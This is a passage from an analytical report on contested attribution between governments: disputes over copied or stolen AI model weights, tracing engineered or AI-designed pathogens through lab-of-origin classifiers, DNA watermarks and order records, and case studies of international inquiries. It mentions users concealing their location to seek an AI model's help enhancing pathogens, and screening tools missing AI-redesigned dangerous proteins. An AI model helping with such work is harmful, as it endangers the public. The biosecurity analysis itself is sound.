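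The dispute over Huawei's Pangu a year later did not end that way. Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE at the end of June 2025. Within days, an anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group measured the spread of the numbers in certain matrices in each layer of a model, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. The curves for Pangu and Qwen had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

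Huawei's research lab denied on 5 July that it had trained Pangu from another company's model. A reply posted in the name of Pangu's developers disputed the method, reporting that the same calculation gave correlations above 0.8 for pairs of models that nobody suspected of copying. If so, a correlation of 0.927 is much weaker evidence of copying. Many networks may develop similar curves simply because they have similar structures and training methods. An anonymous text, supposedly by a member of the Pangu team, then alleged that colleagues had copied other companies' models. Nobody has publicly confirmed who wrote it.

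HonestAGI's number came without a well-founded false-alarm rate, so readers could not tell whether it was evidence of copying or ordinary. The shuffling tests supply such a rate. Both sets of weights were public and specialists anywhere could have repeated the work, but the dispute still did not end in agreement. It was between two Chinese companies, and no government was accusing another. If Huawei's model had resembled an American one, each government could have picked the calculation it preferred. Investigators would do better to choose the test, the unrelated comparison models and the threshold before anyone looks at the suspected model.

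### When weights leak

Suppose an American developer finds its unreleased model running behind a website in Shenzhen, and specialists from both countries agree that the weights are the developer's. The Chinese company running the site says it found the file on an internet forum, which may be true. A copied file is identical to the original and carries no record of who has held it, so matching the weights doesn't show who stole them.

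An employee, a contractor, a cloud company's technician, a criminal gang or an intelligence service might have taken the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) lists 38 ways to attack a developer's systems to steal weights. After the theft, the file may pass through several buyers before anyone runs it where outsiders can see. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week a copy was on a public file-sharing network. Knowing which model it was didn't reveal who had passed it on.

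A developer that puts a different watermark in each customer's copy of a model can trace a leaked file to the customer that received it. In January 2024 somebody uploaded an unfamiliar model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of models from Mistral, a French developer. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model and said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy. A watermark alone can't show whether a customer's employee leaked the file or a hacker stole it from the customer's network.

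The best evidence of who stole a model's weights is likely to be in the developer's own records of who opened the files and how much data left its network. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte, which is a lot to move unnoticed. But the copy may surface months later, when the logs no longer exist. The developer may also not want to publish records that show how poor its security was.

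If an American lab's weights were stolen, Washington would almost certainly suspect China first. Suspicion would fall mostly on China because many leading Chinese labs publish their weights, leaving little to steal. Beijing responded to accusations of distillation by saying that everyone does it. It could not say that about stolen weights, so it would have to deny the charge outright or blame somebody else. The two governments kept talking after the theft of US personnel files in 2015, but stolen weights might help someone attack a port, which those files could not.

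The American developer would probably know that its model had been stolen long before it knew who had taken it. In the meantime, Washington could tell Beijing what the model can do without accusing anyone.

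## Tracing an engineered or AI-designed pathogen

Laboratories in many countries can sequence the pathogen from a suspicious outbreak within days and agree on its full genome, but still disagree about whether anyone engineered it, which laboratory did so, and whether an AI model helped. Similarly, specialists can match a stolen AI model to its developer without learning who stole it.

There is no public record of an AI-assisted outbreak with a disputed origin. In September 2026, Guerra was still urging governments to build defences before AI-enabled biological weapons became "demonstrably effective" (*Newly created viruses are a warning*). Evidence about how such a dispute might unfold therefore comes from older outbreaks and tests on harmless DNA.

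In a hypothetical case, a new respiratory virus spreads through San Francisco. American analysts announce that part of its genome looks engineered and that a computer program ranks a state laboratory in southern China as the most likely designer. An American AI company adds that someone had used an account registered to a Chinese university to ask its model about related viruses. Beijing replies that the virus is natural, that the program was trained mostly on American data, and that anyone can fake an account. The ranking is meaningless if the virus is natural, because there was no designer, and it could be wrong even if the virus was engineered.

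### Was it engineered?

Engineering can leave obvious marks in a pathogen's genome, such as a gene from an unrelated organism, or subtle ones, such as a few changed letters. *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025), by Oliver Crook, Anemone Franz and Aaron Maiwald in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes several limits of current detection. Detection programs typically look for one kind of change, such as large insertions, and struggle with others. Some laboratory methods leave no detectable mark. Databases of supposedly natural sequences also contain mislabelled engineered ones, so programs trained on them learn to treat some engineered sequences as natural.

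False alarms are also a problem. In a test by its developers, *Synsor*, a program that classifies DNA as engineered or natural, wrongly flagged 16 of 517 stretches of DNA from natural yeast, or 3.1%. The stretches came from four sets of genomic data, and each set contained at least three false flags, so an investigator who treated one flagged stretch as proof would have called all four engineered. Natural outbreaks also vastly outnumber engineered ones, so most alarms from a program with this error rate would be false.

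Specialists can interpret the same feature in opposite ways, as they did with the furin cleavage site in the COVID-19 virus. Even if both governments agreed that someone had engineered the San Francisco virus, they could still disagree about whether it was a weapon or had escaped from a laboratory studying it.

### Matching a design to a laboratory

Genetic engineering attribution means inferring from a DNA sequence which laboratory or method produced it. Biologists can usually reach the same result in several ways, and their choice depends partly on training, habit and what they have in stock. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020) calls the sum of these choices a "methodological signature".

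Researchers have tested the idea almost entirely on plasmids, small DNA molecules from bacteria that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a non-profit repository, stores tens of thousands of them and records which laboratory deposited each one, so a program can learn from examples with known answers. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, built an early classifier of this kind, which works in four steps:

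1. It turns a plasmid into a grid that records which of the four DNA letters stands at each position.
2. It slides 128 filters along the grid, each 12 letters wide, and notes the best match for each. Training determines which patterns the filters look for.
3. It combines the matches into a score *A* for each of 827 laboratories.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities.

For laboratory *i*, the last step is

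*P*(*i*) = exp(*A*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*A*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the laboratories on the list. The classifier picked the right laboratory 48% of the time, compared with about 0.12% for random guessing. Most plasmids had no single telltale feature. The classifier recognised combinations of choices that were each quite common.

Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, used a network that processes a plasmid as a series of recurring DNA "words". They also gave it six simple facts about each plasmid, such as growth temperature and antibiotic resistance, and raised the accuracy to 70%. They wanted investigators to be able to weigh the result against other evidence, so they checked the network's calibration, meaning whether predictions made with 80% confidence, for example, are right 80% of the time. After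 an adjustment, the network's confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points.

In 2020, 299 teams submitted predictions to a public competition that used the same data. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod et al., 2022) reported that the best team named the right laboratory 82% of the time. Calibration was much worse. For three of the four prizewinners, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. The competition rewarded only how well teams ranked the laboratories, so an investigator could use the winners' lists but should not quote their percentages to a foreign government.

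*PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that compares stretches of DNA directly and can show which ones produced a match. The method in *Deep metric learning improves lab of origin prediction of genetically engineered plasmids* (Camargo and Soares, 2021) needs fewer examples. With a tenth of the sequences, it still put the right laboratory among its first ten guesses 76% of the time.

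| Classifier | Choices | First guess right | Right laboratory in first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 827 laboratories | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 1,314 categories | 70% | 85% |
| Competition winner, 2020 | 1,314 categories | 82% | 95% |
| Wang and colleagues | Addgene depositors | 76% | 85% |
| Camargo and Soares (all sequences) | Plasmid laboratories | Not stated in abstract | 90% |

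An accused laboratory would care more about whether the program could rule it out. Crook and colleagues therefore measured how many suspects a list needs to include the true laboratory nearly every time. The winning team needed 11 names to include it 95% of the time. To reach 99%, even a combination of the four winning programs needed 177. So a laboratory ranked 500th could cite the result in its defence, but one ranked 50th could not, although it would very probably be innocent.

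Alley and colleagues also tried to identify the country of origin, which Washington and Beijing would argue about. Their program distinguished American plasmids from foreign ones 84% of the time. When they excluded the American plasmids, it picked the right country out of 33 possibilities in 76% of cases. But American laboratories had deposited more than half of the plasmids, and the program did worse on countries with few examples. In the San Francisco case, Beijing's complaint about American data would be reasonable.

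### From known plasmids to an unknown virus

These programs can name only laboratories that appear in their training data. Addgene's depositors are mostly academics who wanted to share their work. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, at Biosafety Level 3 and above, are largely missing, and a secret weapons laboratory would not deposit anything. Crook, Franz and Maiwald add that too few engineered pathogen genomes are public to train a reliable program. For viral vectors, which are viruses disabled for use in research and medicine, they estimate that a good program would need 10 to 100 times the thousand or so examples that Addgene holds.

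*Safety by design*, a review of biosecurity in synthetic genomics, notes that nobody knows how well attribution works when a laboratory switches to an organism it hasn't engineered before, when the sequence is incomplete, or when a sample contains several organisms, as wastewater does.

The classifier's probabilities always sum to one across the laboratories on its list, so if the true laboratory is missing, the program assigns all the probability to the wrong ones. The competition data did include a category called "Unknown Engineered", but it covered laboratories that had deposited fewer than ten plasmids. Those are still academic depositors, and a program that learns to recognise them may not recognise a covert laboratory.

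A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Suppose investigators run the winning program on 100 engineered viruses, and assume generously that it works as well on viruses as on plasmids. Only 20 of the viruses come from laboratories in its data. The program names a laboratory for each of those 20 and gets 16 right. For the other 80, it answers "unknown" half the time and names an innocent laboratory the other half. It would then have made 60 accusations, of which only 16, or 27%, were correct, despite its 82% accuracy in the competition.

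The innocent laboratories would also probably be ones that do similar research to the laboratory responsible. Alley and colleagues tested their program on a plasmid that was not in their data, from Christopher Voigt's laboratory. The program assigned a probability of about 25% each to Voigt's group and to another group with overlapping research. This is only one example, but if the San Francisco virus were a coronavirus and the data included only one Chinese laboratory that engineers coronaviruses, that laboratory might rank first simply because it works in the same field.

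A correct match would not prove guilt, because biologists share strains and plasmids. Nielsen and Voigt compare a laboratory's signature to the brand of battery in a bomb, since the brand doesn't make the battery company a suspect. In 1984 members of the Rajneeshee cult in Oregon poisoned salad bars with *Salmonella*. Investigators turned to the cult after an informant spoke up, then matched the bacteria to a culture tube in its secret laboratory. They traced the strain to ATCC, a commercial supplier that had nothing to do with the attack.

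Crook, Franz and Maiwald want governments to collect sequences from high-containment laboratories under strict access controls, perhaps with government agencies taking over the research. They also want programs that outsiders can check. Achieving both would be hard between rivals like the United States and China. Neither government has reason to trust a ranking that the other's classified program produced from secret data.

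### What genetics settled in the anthrax case

In September and October 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Some people initially suspected al-Qaeda and Iraq. Nobody had engineered the bacteria, so investigators could look for a matching sample instead of trying to identify a designer by style.

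The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which American laboratories used in research, so a domestic source was more likely. A small share of the bacteria grew into unusual-looking colonies, and scientists traced their appearance to particular mutations. The FBI collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories and tested them for four of the mutations. Eight samples had all four, and the FBI linked all eight to one flask at the US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

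More than a hundred people could have had access to material from the flask. The FBI used ordinary detective work to narrow them down to Bruce Ivins, the scientist responsible for the flask. Ivins died by suicide in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, and the FBI closed the case in 2010. Alley and colleagues report that the investigation took nearly a decade and cost about $100 million.

In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, reviewed the science at the FBI's request. It found the genetic evidence consistent with a link to the flask, but weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The same mutations might have arisen separately in another culture. If the spores in the letters did come from the flask, they had been grown at least once more after leaving it. The committee concluded that "it is not possible to reach a definitive conclusion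 about the origins" from the scientific evidence alone (quoted by Alley and colleagues).

Genetic analysis still narrowed the investigation from a worldwide list of suspects to a single flask, although it could not identify the person who used it. A satisfactory genome of the anthrax bacterium would have cost about $500,000 in 2001. Sequencing is far cheaper today, so investigators could now compare whole genomes instead of four mutations.

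Cheaper sequencing would not have solved the problem of getting samples, however. The FBI could demand them from American laboratories, but it still depended on scientists to submit the right ones, and it accused Ivins of submitting a misleading sample. In a dispute between Washington and Beijing, neither government could search the other's freezers, and each could suspect the other of withholding samples.

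A 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in England left the same gap on a smaller scale. The strain led investigators to a site at Pirbright, but a public research institute and a vaccine company shared the site, and both worked with that strain. Each could blame the other, even though a cooperative government ran the inquiry.

### Recognising AI-designed DNA

Researchers have already made working viruses from AI-written genomes. *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) reports doing this with bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. The team first released the work in 2025 and published it in *Science* in August 2026. Their models learn to predict DNA much as a chatbot learns to predict text. According to the Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes*, the team tested 285 designs and 16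 worked. Each of the 16 had 67 to 392 mutations not found in its closest natural relative.

The most altered of these genomes was 93.0% identical to a known phage, different enough to count as a new species by some definitions. An investigator who found it in a sewer without knowing its history might well take it for a new natural species, since biologists often discover new phages. Distance from known viruses is therefore poor evidence of AI design. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) makes the related point that evidence from similarity gets weaker as designs become more novel. Laboratory signatures may also get weaker if several laboratories let the same model make their design choices, because a classifier might learn the model's design patterns instead of each laboratory's.

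No established test seems able to tell an unmarked AI-designed genome from one that evolved or that a biologist designed by hand. Developers can instead watermark the DNA a model generates, much as they can watermark text. Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) did this with two DNA-writing models in *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking*. Their key assigns 30 bits, each a 0 or a 1, to every possible next piece of DNA, and the model slightly favours pieces with more 1s. Anyone with the key can later recompute these bits from the sequence.

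In unmarked DNA the bits behave like tosses of a fair coin. If a stretch has *n* bits and *S* of them are 1s, the probability of getting at least that many by luck is

*P* = Pr[Binomial(*n*, ½) ≥ *S*].

The verifier has no information about where the AI-written part begins or which strand to read, so it tests every position on both strands. A sequence of 3,456 letters gives it 16,136 stretches to test, and some will look unusual by chance. The verifier therefore multiplies the smallest *P* by the number of stretches and reports a watermark only if the result is 0.01 or less, which here requires a stretch with a *P* of roughly one in 1.6 million or lower.

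The method found all 3,088 marked sequences from each model. Provatas and colleagues estimated, with 95% confidence, that it would falsely flag no more than 0.85% of ordinary sequences. The watermark also survived light random editing, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. They worked only on computers, so they don't know whether the marked DNA would function in a living organism.

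A developer would also have to choose to add the watermark, and many biological models are already in circulation without one. A positive result would identify the model but not the user. If the San Francisco virus carried the mark of an American model, Beijing could argue that the evidence pointed to the United States. *Securing the Language of Life* (2025) proposes watermarks that pass from AI-written DNA into the proteins it encodes, but these would have the same limitation.

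Companies that make DNA to order already check sequences for danger, though not to trace pathogens. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that screening software missed thousands of AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. They worked with the software's providers on a patch, after which the tools caught about 97% of the most dangerous sequences, according to GlobalSpec. All of the redesigned proteins were computer predictions, so nobody knows how many would have worked.

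The tools in this study didn't have to determine what had designed a sequence, although people sometimes describe it as a test of whether software can detect AI-designed DNA. As *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) explains, screening compares an order with known sequences of concern, so it would raise the same alarm for a natural toxin gene as for an AI-made copy. The distinction also applies to the follow-up, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026), which tested four patched tools on short fragments of redesigned genes. Two detected the fragments reliably, and the other two improved after upgrades.

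Even predicting what an AI-written sequence does can be hard. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) reports on a small classifier that reads the internal activity of a DNA model. The classifier could only weakly distinguish between sequences generated from antibiotic resistance gene prompts and other generated sequences. Sequences generated from those prompts do not necessarily confer resistance, so the paper calls for a test set of sequences whose functions have been confirmed in a laboratory. In the United States, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asked for investment in microbial forensics and attribution alongside screening.

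### Orders, chat logs and laboratory records

Records outside the genome may be more useful than the genome. When someone orders DNA from a company, the company has a record of the sequence, delivery address and payment. If the sequence matched the outbreak pathogen, that record would be a strong lead. Provatas and colleagues mention a proposal, made for designed proteins, to store such orders in repositories that investigators could search only in an emergency. The repositories would help most if companies in both the US and China took part. Otherwise, a Chinese company might hold the decisive order but need Beijing's approval to give the data to foreign police.

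Order records also have gaps, so failing to find a matching order would not clear anyone. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that laboratories with their own DNA-making machines can bypass both a supplier's customer checks and the monitoring of orders across suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2026) notes that screening varies between companies and that the customer named in an order may not exist.

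AI companies also hold records of misuse. In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of Claude that included biological research. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) counts five cases in which users hid their countries while asking for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic banned accounts associated with the research. It did not name the scientists, their institutions or their countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

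The uncertainty is understandable. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Vaccine researchers write grant applications too, as weapons scientists may. Users in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude also have an ordinary reason to hide where they are. Anthropic withheld the names, which avoided an accusation it might have been unable to support. If an outbreak followed, however, the company would come under great pressure to release the names, and the US government might present an ambiguous conversation as proof of a weapons programme.

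In the San Francisco case, the logs would be more convincing if they contained part of the virus's sequence, dated before the first infection. General questions about related viruses would prove little, since thousands of researchers might ask them. Investigators would need to confirm the account's link to a Chinese university separately, through payment records or the university.

AI companies' chat logs may also miss the design work. Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, argues that specialised models matter more than chatbots for designing biological products. A laboratory that runs such a model on its own computers leaves no chat logs with an AI company. Kaelber also thinks that AI can't replace access to vital parts of the biological supply chain. If so, purchases of equipment and materials would still leave a trace, even if the design work did not.

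The best evidence would probably be in the suspected laboratory, as it was with the culture tube in Oregon and the flask at Fort Detrick. Dated notebooks and frozen samples could show that its scientists had the virus before the outbreak. But the accused government would control them, as China did in Wuhan. Even experts sent under the UN's mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks would need that government's permission to enter. If they found no matching sample, that would not rule the laboratory out, since it could have destroyed the sample before they arrived.

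## Why governments reject the findings of international investigations

As the Wuhan case showed, a government may keep investigators out without knowing what they would find. It may expect a bad finding to hurt more than a good one would help. Political scientists call this blame avoidance, which means acting to escape blame even if that prevents people from finding out what happened. Both the accusers and the accused do this.

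### When an unknown cause is worth more than a known one

Weaver (1986) argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians try harder to avoid blame for unpopular actions than to claim credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. His list of tactics includes keeping a subject off the agenda, finding a scapegoat and passing the buck. Hood, in *The Blame Game*, adds presentational tactics, such as changing the subject, and operational ones, in which officials choose procedures that leave nobody clearly responsible. Both kinds appeared in Beijing in early 2020. The order to hand over or destroy virus samples limited what anyone could later prove, and the suggestion that the US Army had brought the virus to Wuhan changed the subject.

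A simple calculation extends the idea to inquiries. Let *p* be a government's estimate of the probability that an inquiry will go against it. An adverse finding costs it blame *b*, and a favourable one brings credit *c*. If it refuses to cooperate, it stays under suspicion, which costs *s*. Cooperating is the better choice when (1 − *p*)*c* − *pb* > −*s*, or

*p* < (*c* + *s*) / (*c* + *b*).

With invented values of *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, a government that weighed blame no more than credit (*b* = 1) would cooperate whenever it put the risk of an adverse finding below 75%. If it weighed blame three times as much (*b* = 3), the limit would fall to 37.5%. A government that saw a 60% chance of being cleared, and so a 40% risk of an adverse finding, would then refuse, as Beijing may have done over COVID-19.

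Even a government that is certain of its innocence may refuse, because *p* is also high if it expects the investigators to be hostile.

The accuser may also prefer to leave its case untested, even when it is fairly sure of it. Once its leaders have publicly blamed a rival, they could be blamed for a false charge if an inquiry clears the rival. They gain little at home if the inquiry confirms the charge, because most people there already believe it.

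Officials may overestimate how much admitting fault would hurt them. Miller and Reeves, in *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here*, found in experiments that people thought better of leaders who accepted responsibility for a crisis than of leaders who deflected it. But those leaders were answering to their own citizens, whereas a government that admits to harming another country may also face sanctions and claims for compensation.

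### Proof that the accuser won't show

An accuser that publishes its best evidence may reveal the source. Carnegie and Carson call this the disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. In the imagined port attack, Washington might know from an intercepted call that a Chinese ministry gave the order. If Washington published the transcript, the ministry would stop using that line.

Disclosing intelligence can make it harder to collect more. President Kennedy's publication of photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962 won the United States wide support, but the CIA later concluded that the disclosures had impaired its ability to collect intelligence. In the mid-1990s Washington helped set up and fund the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and wanted it to succeed, but refused to give it intelligence that linked senior leaders to atrocities.

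Governments often try to protect sensitive details by publishing only their conclusion. Carnegie and Carson see two problems with this. Investigators can't check or build on a bare conclusion, and a sceptical audience has good reason to suspect manipulation because the accuser nearly always has a stake in the result. The American agencies' claim that Beijing was probably aware of the distillation campaigns had this weakness.

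Accused parties also face the dilemma of whether to disclose secrets, which may be commercial as well as intelligence-related. In a trade dispute over shipbuilding, South Korea refused to give the European Union details of its companies' costs, saying that disclosure would harm their competitive position. The Europeans could not tell whether South Korea was protecting its companies or hiding a violation. If a Chinese AI company declined to show its server logs or model weights, Washington would face the same uncertainty.

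Carnegie and Carson's remedy is an international body that receives the evidence in confidence, checks it and publishes only its conclusions. It needs secure systems and a reputation for unbiased technical work. Its secrecy need not be perfect, because governments will share more if it lowers the risk of leaks. One official told them that member states expected a few countries known for cyber espionage to get into some of the organisation's systems, but that the systems still helped keep everyone else out. That would help little in a dispute between the United States and China, since each would mainly want to keep its evidence from the other.

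The arrangement also gives power to whoever holds the intelligence, because a government can hand over evidence against its rivals and withhold evidence against its friends. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that publicising violations can weaken a rule by revealing how often states break it, so even an honest enforcer may choose which violations to publicise.

### Korean Air Lines 007

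| Case | Who investigated | Who controlled the main evidence | Who rejected the finding | Relations afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean airliner, first inquiry (1983) | UN aviation agency | Soviet Union, which hid the flight recorders | Soviet Union | Missile talks continued for 11 weeks |
| Korean airliner, second inquiry (1993) | UN aviation agency | Russia, which handed the recorders over | No government disputed the main cause | Already much improved |
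| *Cheonan* (2010) | South Korea, with experts from four friendly countries | South Korea | North Korea; China and Russia did not endorse it | South Korea cut most trade |
| MH17 (2014) | Dutch-led technical and criminal inquiries | Several countries, including Russia | Russia | Russia left talks on responsibility in 2020 |
| Nord Stream (2022) | Germany, Denmark and Sweden, separately | The same three countries | Ukraine denies involvement; Russia blames others | German support for Ukraine continued |

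On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean Air Lines Boeing 747 that had strayed over Soviet territory on its way from Alaska to Seoul. All 269 people on board died. Moscow at first implied that the plane had flown on. Five days later it admitted that a fighter had stopped the flight, which it called an American spying mission.

This time the United States disclosed its intelligence. It played recordings of the fighter pilot's radio messages in the UN Security Council, which revealed what a Japanese listening post could hear. The recordings proved that a Soviet pilot had fired, but not that he knew his target was an airliner. President Reagan said no pilot could have mistaken it for anything else. American intelligence analysts soon suspected that Soviet commanders had mistaken it for a US reconnaissance plane that had been flying in the area that night. The administration had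 a strong case that the Soviet Union had killed 269 people, but weakened it by claiming without proof that the pilot knew the plane was an airliner.

Investigators from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, reported that December that the crew had probably made a navigation mistake, but they could not determine which one without the flight recorders. Soviet divers had recovered the recorders that autumn. In a memorandum that became public in 1992, the Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB advised keeping them secret, partly because each side could use the data to support its own version of events.

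Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president after the Soviet collapse, released the memorandum and gave ICAO the recordings. The second inquiry found that the crew had left the autopilot on a fixed compass heading and failed to notice, and that the Soviet air defences had not done all they could to identify the plane. These findings contradicted what both governments had claimed in 1983. They did Yeltsin little harm, because any blame fell on Communist leaders he had helped remove.

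The two superpowers were able to negotiate and agree on air safety measures without first settling their ten-year dispute over what had happened to the Korean airliner. Their Geneva negotiations on medium-range missiles went ahead within days of the shooting, though the Soviet delegation walked out in late November over the arrival of American missiles in Western Europe. In 1984, ICAO's member states unanimously adopted a rule against using weapons on civil aircraft in flight. The following year, the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union agreed to link their air traffic controllers in the North Pacific.

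### The *Cheonan*

The South Korean warship *Cheonan* broke in two near the sea border with North Korea on 26 March 2010, and 46 sailors died. South Korea led the inquiry and brought in experts from the United States, Britain, Australia and Sweden. Five days before the team published its conclusions, searchers dredged up parts of a torpedo's propulsion system that matched a North Korean design. The investigators concluded that a North Korean submarine had fired the torpedo.

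North Korea denied responsibility and offered to send its own inspectors, but South Korea refused to receive them. Russia sent naval experts to examine the wreck but never published their report. The Security Council then condemned the attack without naming an attacker and took note of North Korea's denial. North Korea called this a diplomatic victory.

Four foreign delegations made South Korea's finding more credible to friendly governments, but Sweden was the only one of the four countries without a military alliance with the United States. A Chinese expert on the team would have made it harder for China to stay neutral, but might also have blocked or softened the conclusion. South Korea got a clear finding that its opponents could ignore. The WHO study in Wuhan, which had equal numbers of Chinese and international experts, produced an agreed text that few people outside China trusted.

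South Korea cut most trade with the North that May. In November North Korea shelled a South Korean island and killed four people. Contacts eventually recovered without the North admitting to the sinking. In 2018 South Korea received Kim Yong-chol at the closing of the Winter Olympics, although many South Koreans held the North Korean general responsible for the sinking.

### MH17

A missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board. Four days later, Russia joined a unanimous UN Security Council vote for an independent international investigation. The Dutch Safety Board led the technical inquiry and concluded in 2015 that a Soviet-designed Buk missile had brought down the plane. The board did not say who was responsible, because air safety inquiries don't assign blame. The Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine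 ran a joint criminal investigation. Russia vetoed a proposal for a UN tribunal in July 2015. In November 2022, a Dutch court convicted two Russians and a Ukrainian in their absence.

Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia leaves debate between Australia and Netherlands in case about MH17 downing* (2024) reports that when Russia left the ICAO case over MH17 in June 2024, it complained that it had been excluded from the investigation. The criminal team did exclude Russia, but the technical inquiry included an official Russian representative, and Russia rejected its findings too. Meduza's *Russia appeals U.N. aviation authority ruling holding it responsible for 2014 downing* (2025) reports Russia's further complaint that an "interested party", the Netherlands, led the work and relied on fabricated Ukrainian evidence. The objection to Ukraine's role has some force, since Ukraine also had Buk missiles and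 was fighting the separatists who held the area. But the Netherlands lost 196 citizens, and a rule excluding every country with victims would exclude those most willing to pay for an investigation.

The disclosure dilemma arose here too. American officials said their satellites had detected the launch, but the United States has never published the images. It gave investigators a written summary and let a Dutch prosecutor see the underlying material. This was close to the confidential checking that Carnegie and Carson recommend, but the checker came from a close US ally, so Moscow had no reason to trust the result.

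Two international bodies ruled against Russia in 2025. In May the ICAO Council, which represents 36 governments, found that Russia had broken the rule on civil aircraft that states adopted after the Korean disaster. ICAO called it the Council's first decision on the merits of a dispute between member states. In July the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible for the 298 deaths. According to *European Court of Human Rights* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025), the judges also treated Russia's poor cooperation and continued denial as violations in themselves. This raised *s*, the penalty for refusing, in the calculation above. But Russia had stopped being bound by the human rights convention in 2022, and *ECHR finds Russia responsible for downing MH17* (Coynash, 2025) points out that it had already signalled that it would ignore the judgment.

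Russia appealed against the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice. According to the American Society of International Law, its main argument is that the aviation treaty doesn't apply during armed conflict. It disputes the evidence and its responsibility for the missile only as a fallback, so it could win without the judges deciding who fired. ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported that Foreign Ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said in November 2026 that the case had reached the merits and that the appeal aimed to expose the investigators' bias.

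The dispute did end one set of talks. The Netherlands and Australia had been discussing state responsibility with Russia since 2019. Russia left in October 2020, three months after the Netherlands took Russia to the European Court of Human Rights. The Dutch government had publicly accused Russia in 2018, before the talks began, so the accusation alone had not prevented them. Legal action ended them, and the American charges against Chinese officers had a similar effect in 2014.

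### Nord Stream

On 26 September 2022, explosions ruptured the Nord Stream gas pipelines between Russia and Germany. Several Western countries at first blamed Russia, and Russia blamed American and British intelligence. Germany, Denmark and Sweden investigated separately.

Russia asked the Security Council in March 2023 to set up an international commission to investigate the Nord Stream sabotage. The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Draft Resolution Establishing Commission to Investigate Sabotage* records three votes in favour, from Russia, China and Brazil, none against and 12 abstentions, so the resolution failed for lack of support. The American delegate said that the three national inquiries were thorough and impartial, according to CGTN's *UNSC rejects resolution on Nord Stream blasts probe* (2023). Russia complained that the three countries had shut it out, which they denied.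 Russia had already told the Council a month earlier that the United States had carried out the sabotage.

China co-sponsored the resolution calling for a UN investigation into the Nord Stream explosions. Its spokesman argued that a UN investigation could work alongside the national ones and "lead to the truth sooner", according to Security Council Report (2023), an organisation that follows the Council's work. In 2021 Beijing had refused a second international study in Wuhan of the origins of Covid-19, while Washington had demanded better access. The two governments swapped positions over Nord Stream. Neither seems to have a settled view on international inquiries, and each supports them when it expects the blame to fall on somebody else.

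The German investigation then led to Ukraine, one of Germany's closest partners. Serhii Kuznietsov, a former Ukrainian army officer, went on trial in Hamburg in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he led a team that sailed from Rostock on a yacht rented with forged papers and planted at least four bombs, according to Newsday's *Former Ukrainian officer goes on trial over Nord Stream gas pipeline blasts* (2026). They also allege in the indictment that Ukrainian state agencies commissioned the attack, according to Meduza's *Germany has stood by Ukraine throughout Russia’s invasion* (2026). Kuznietsov's lawyers say he was in Ukraine at the time, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy denies that his country was involved. The court has not reached a verdict.

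The early accusations against Russia now look wrong, although a German court could still acquit the defendant. If the Security Council had formally blamed Russia in 2022, it would find that hard to retract. The German case also shows that investigators can pursue evidence even when it leads to conclusions their government would rather avoid. The German government declines to comment, citing the independence of the courts, which lets it keep supporting Ukraine while prosecutors accuse Ukrainian agencies. Clemens Fischer, an expert on international law, told the broadcaster ARD that unconditional support would become very difficult if the court found that the Ukrainian government was involved.

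### What made some findings acceptable

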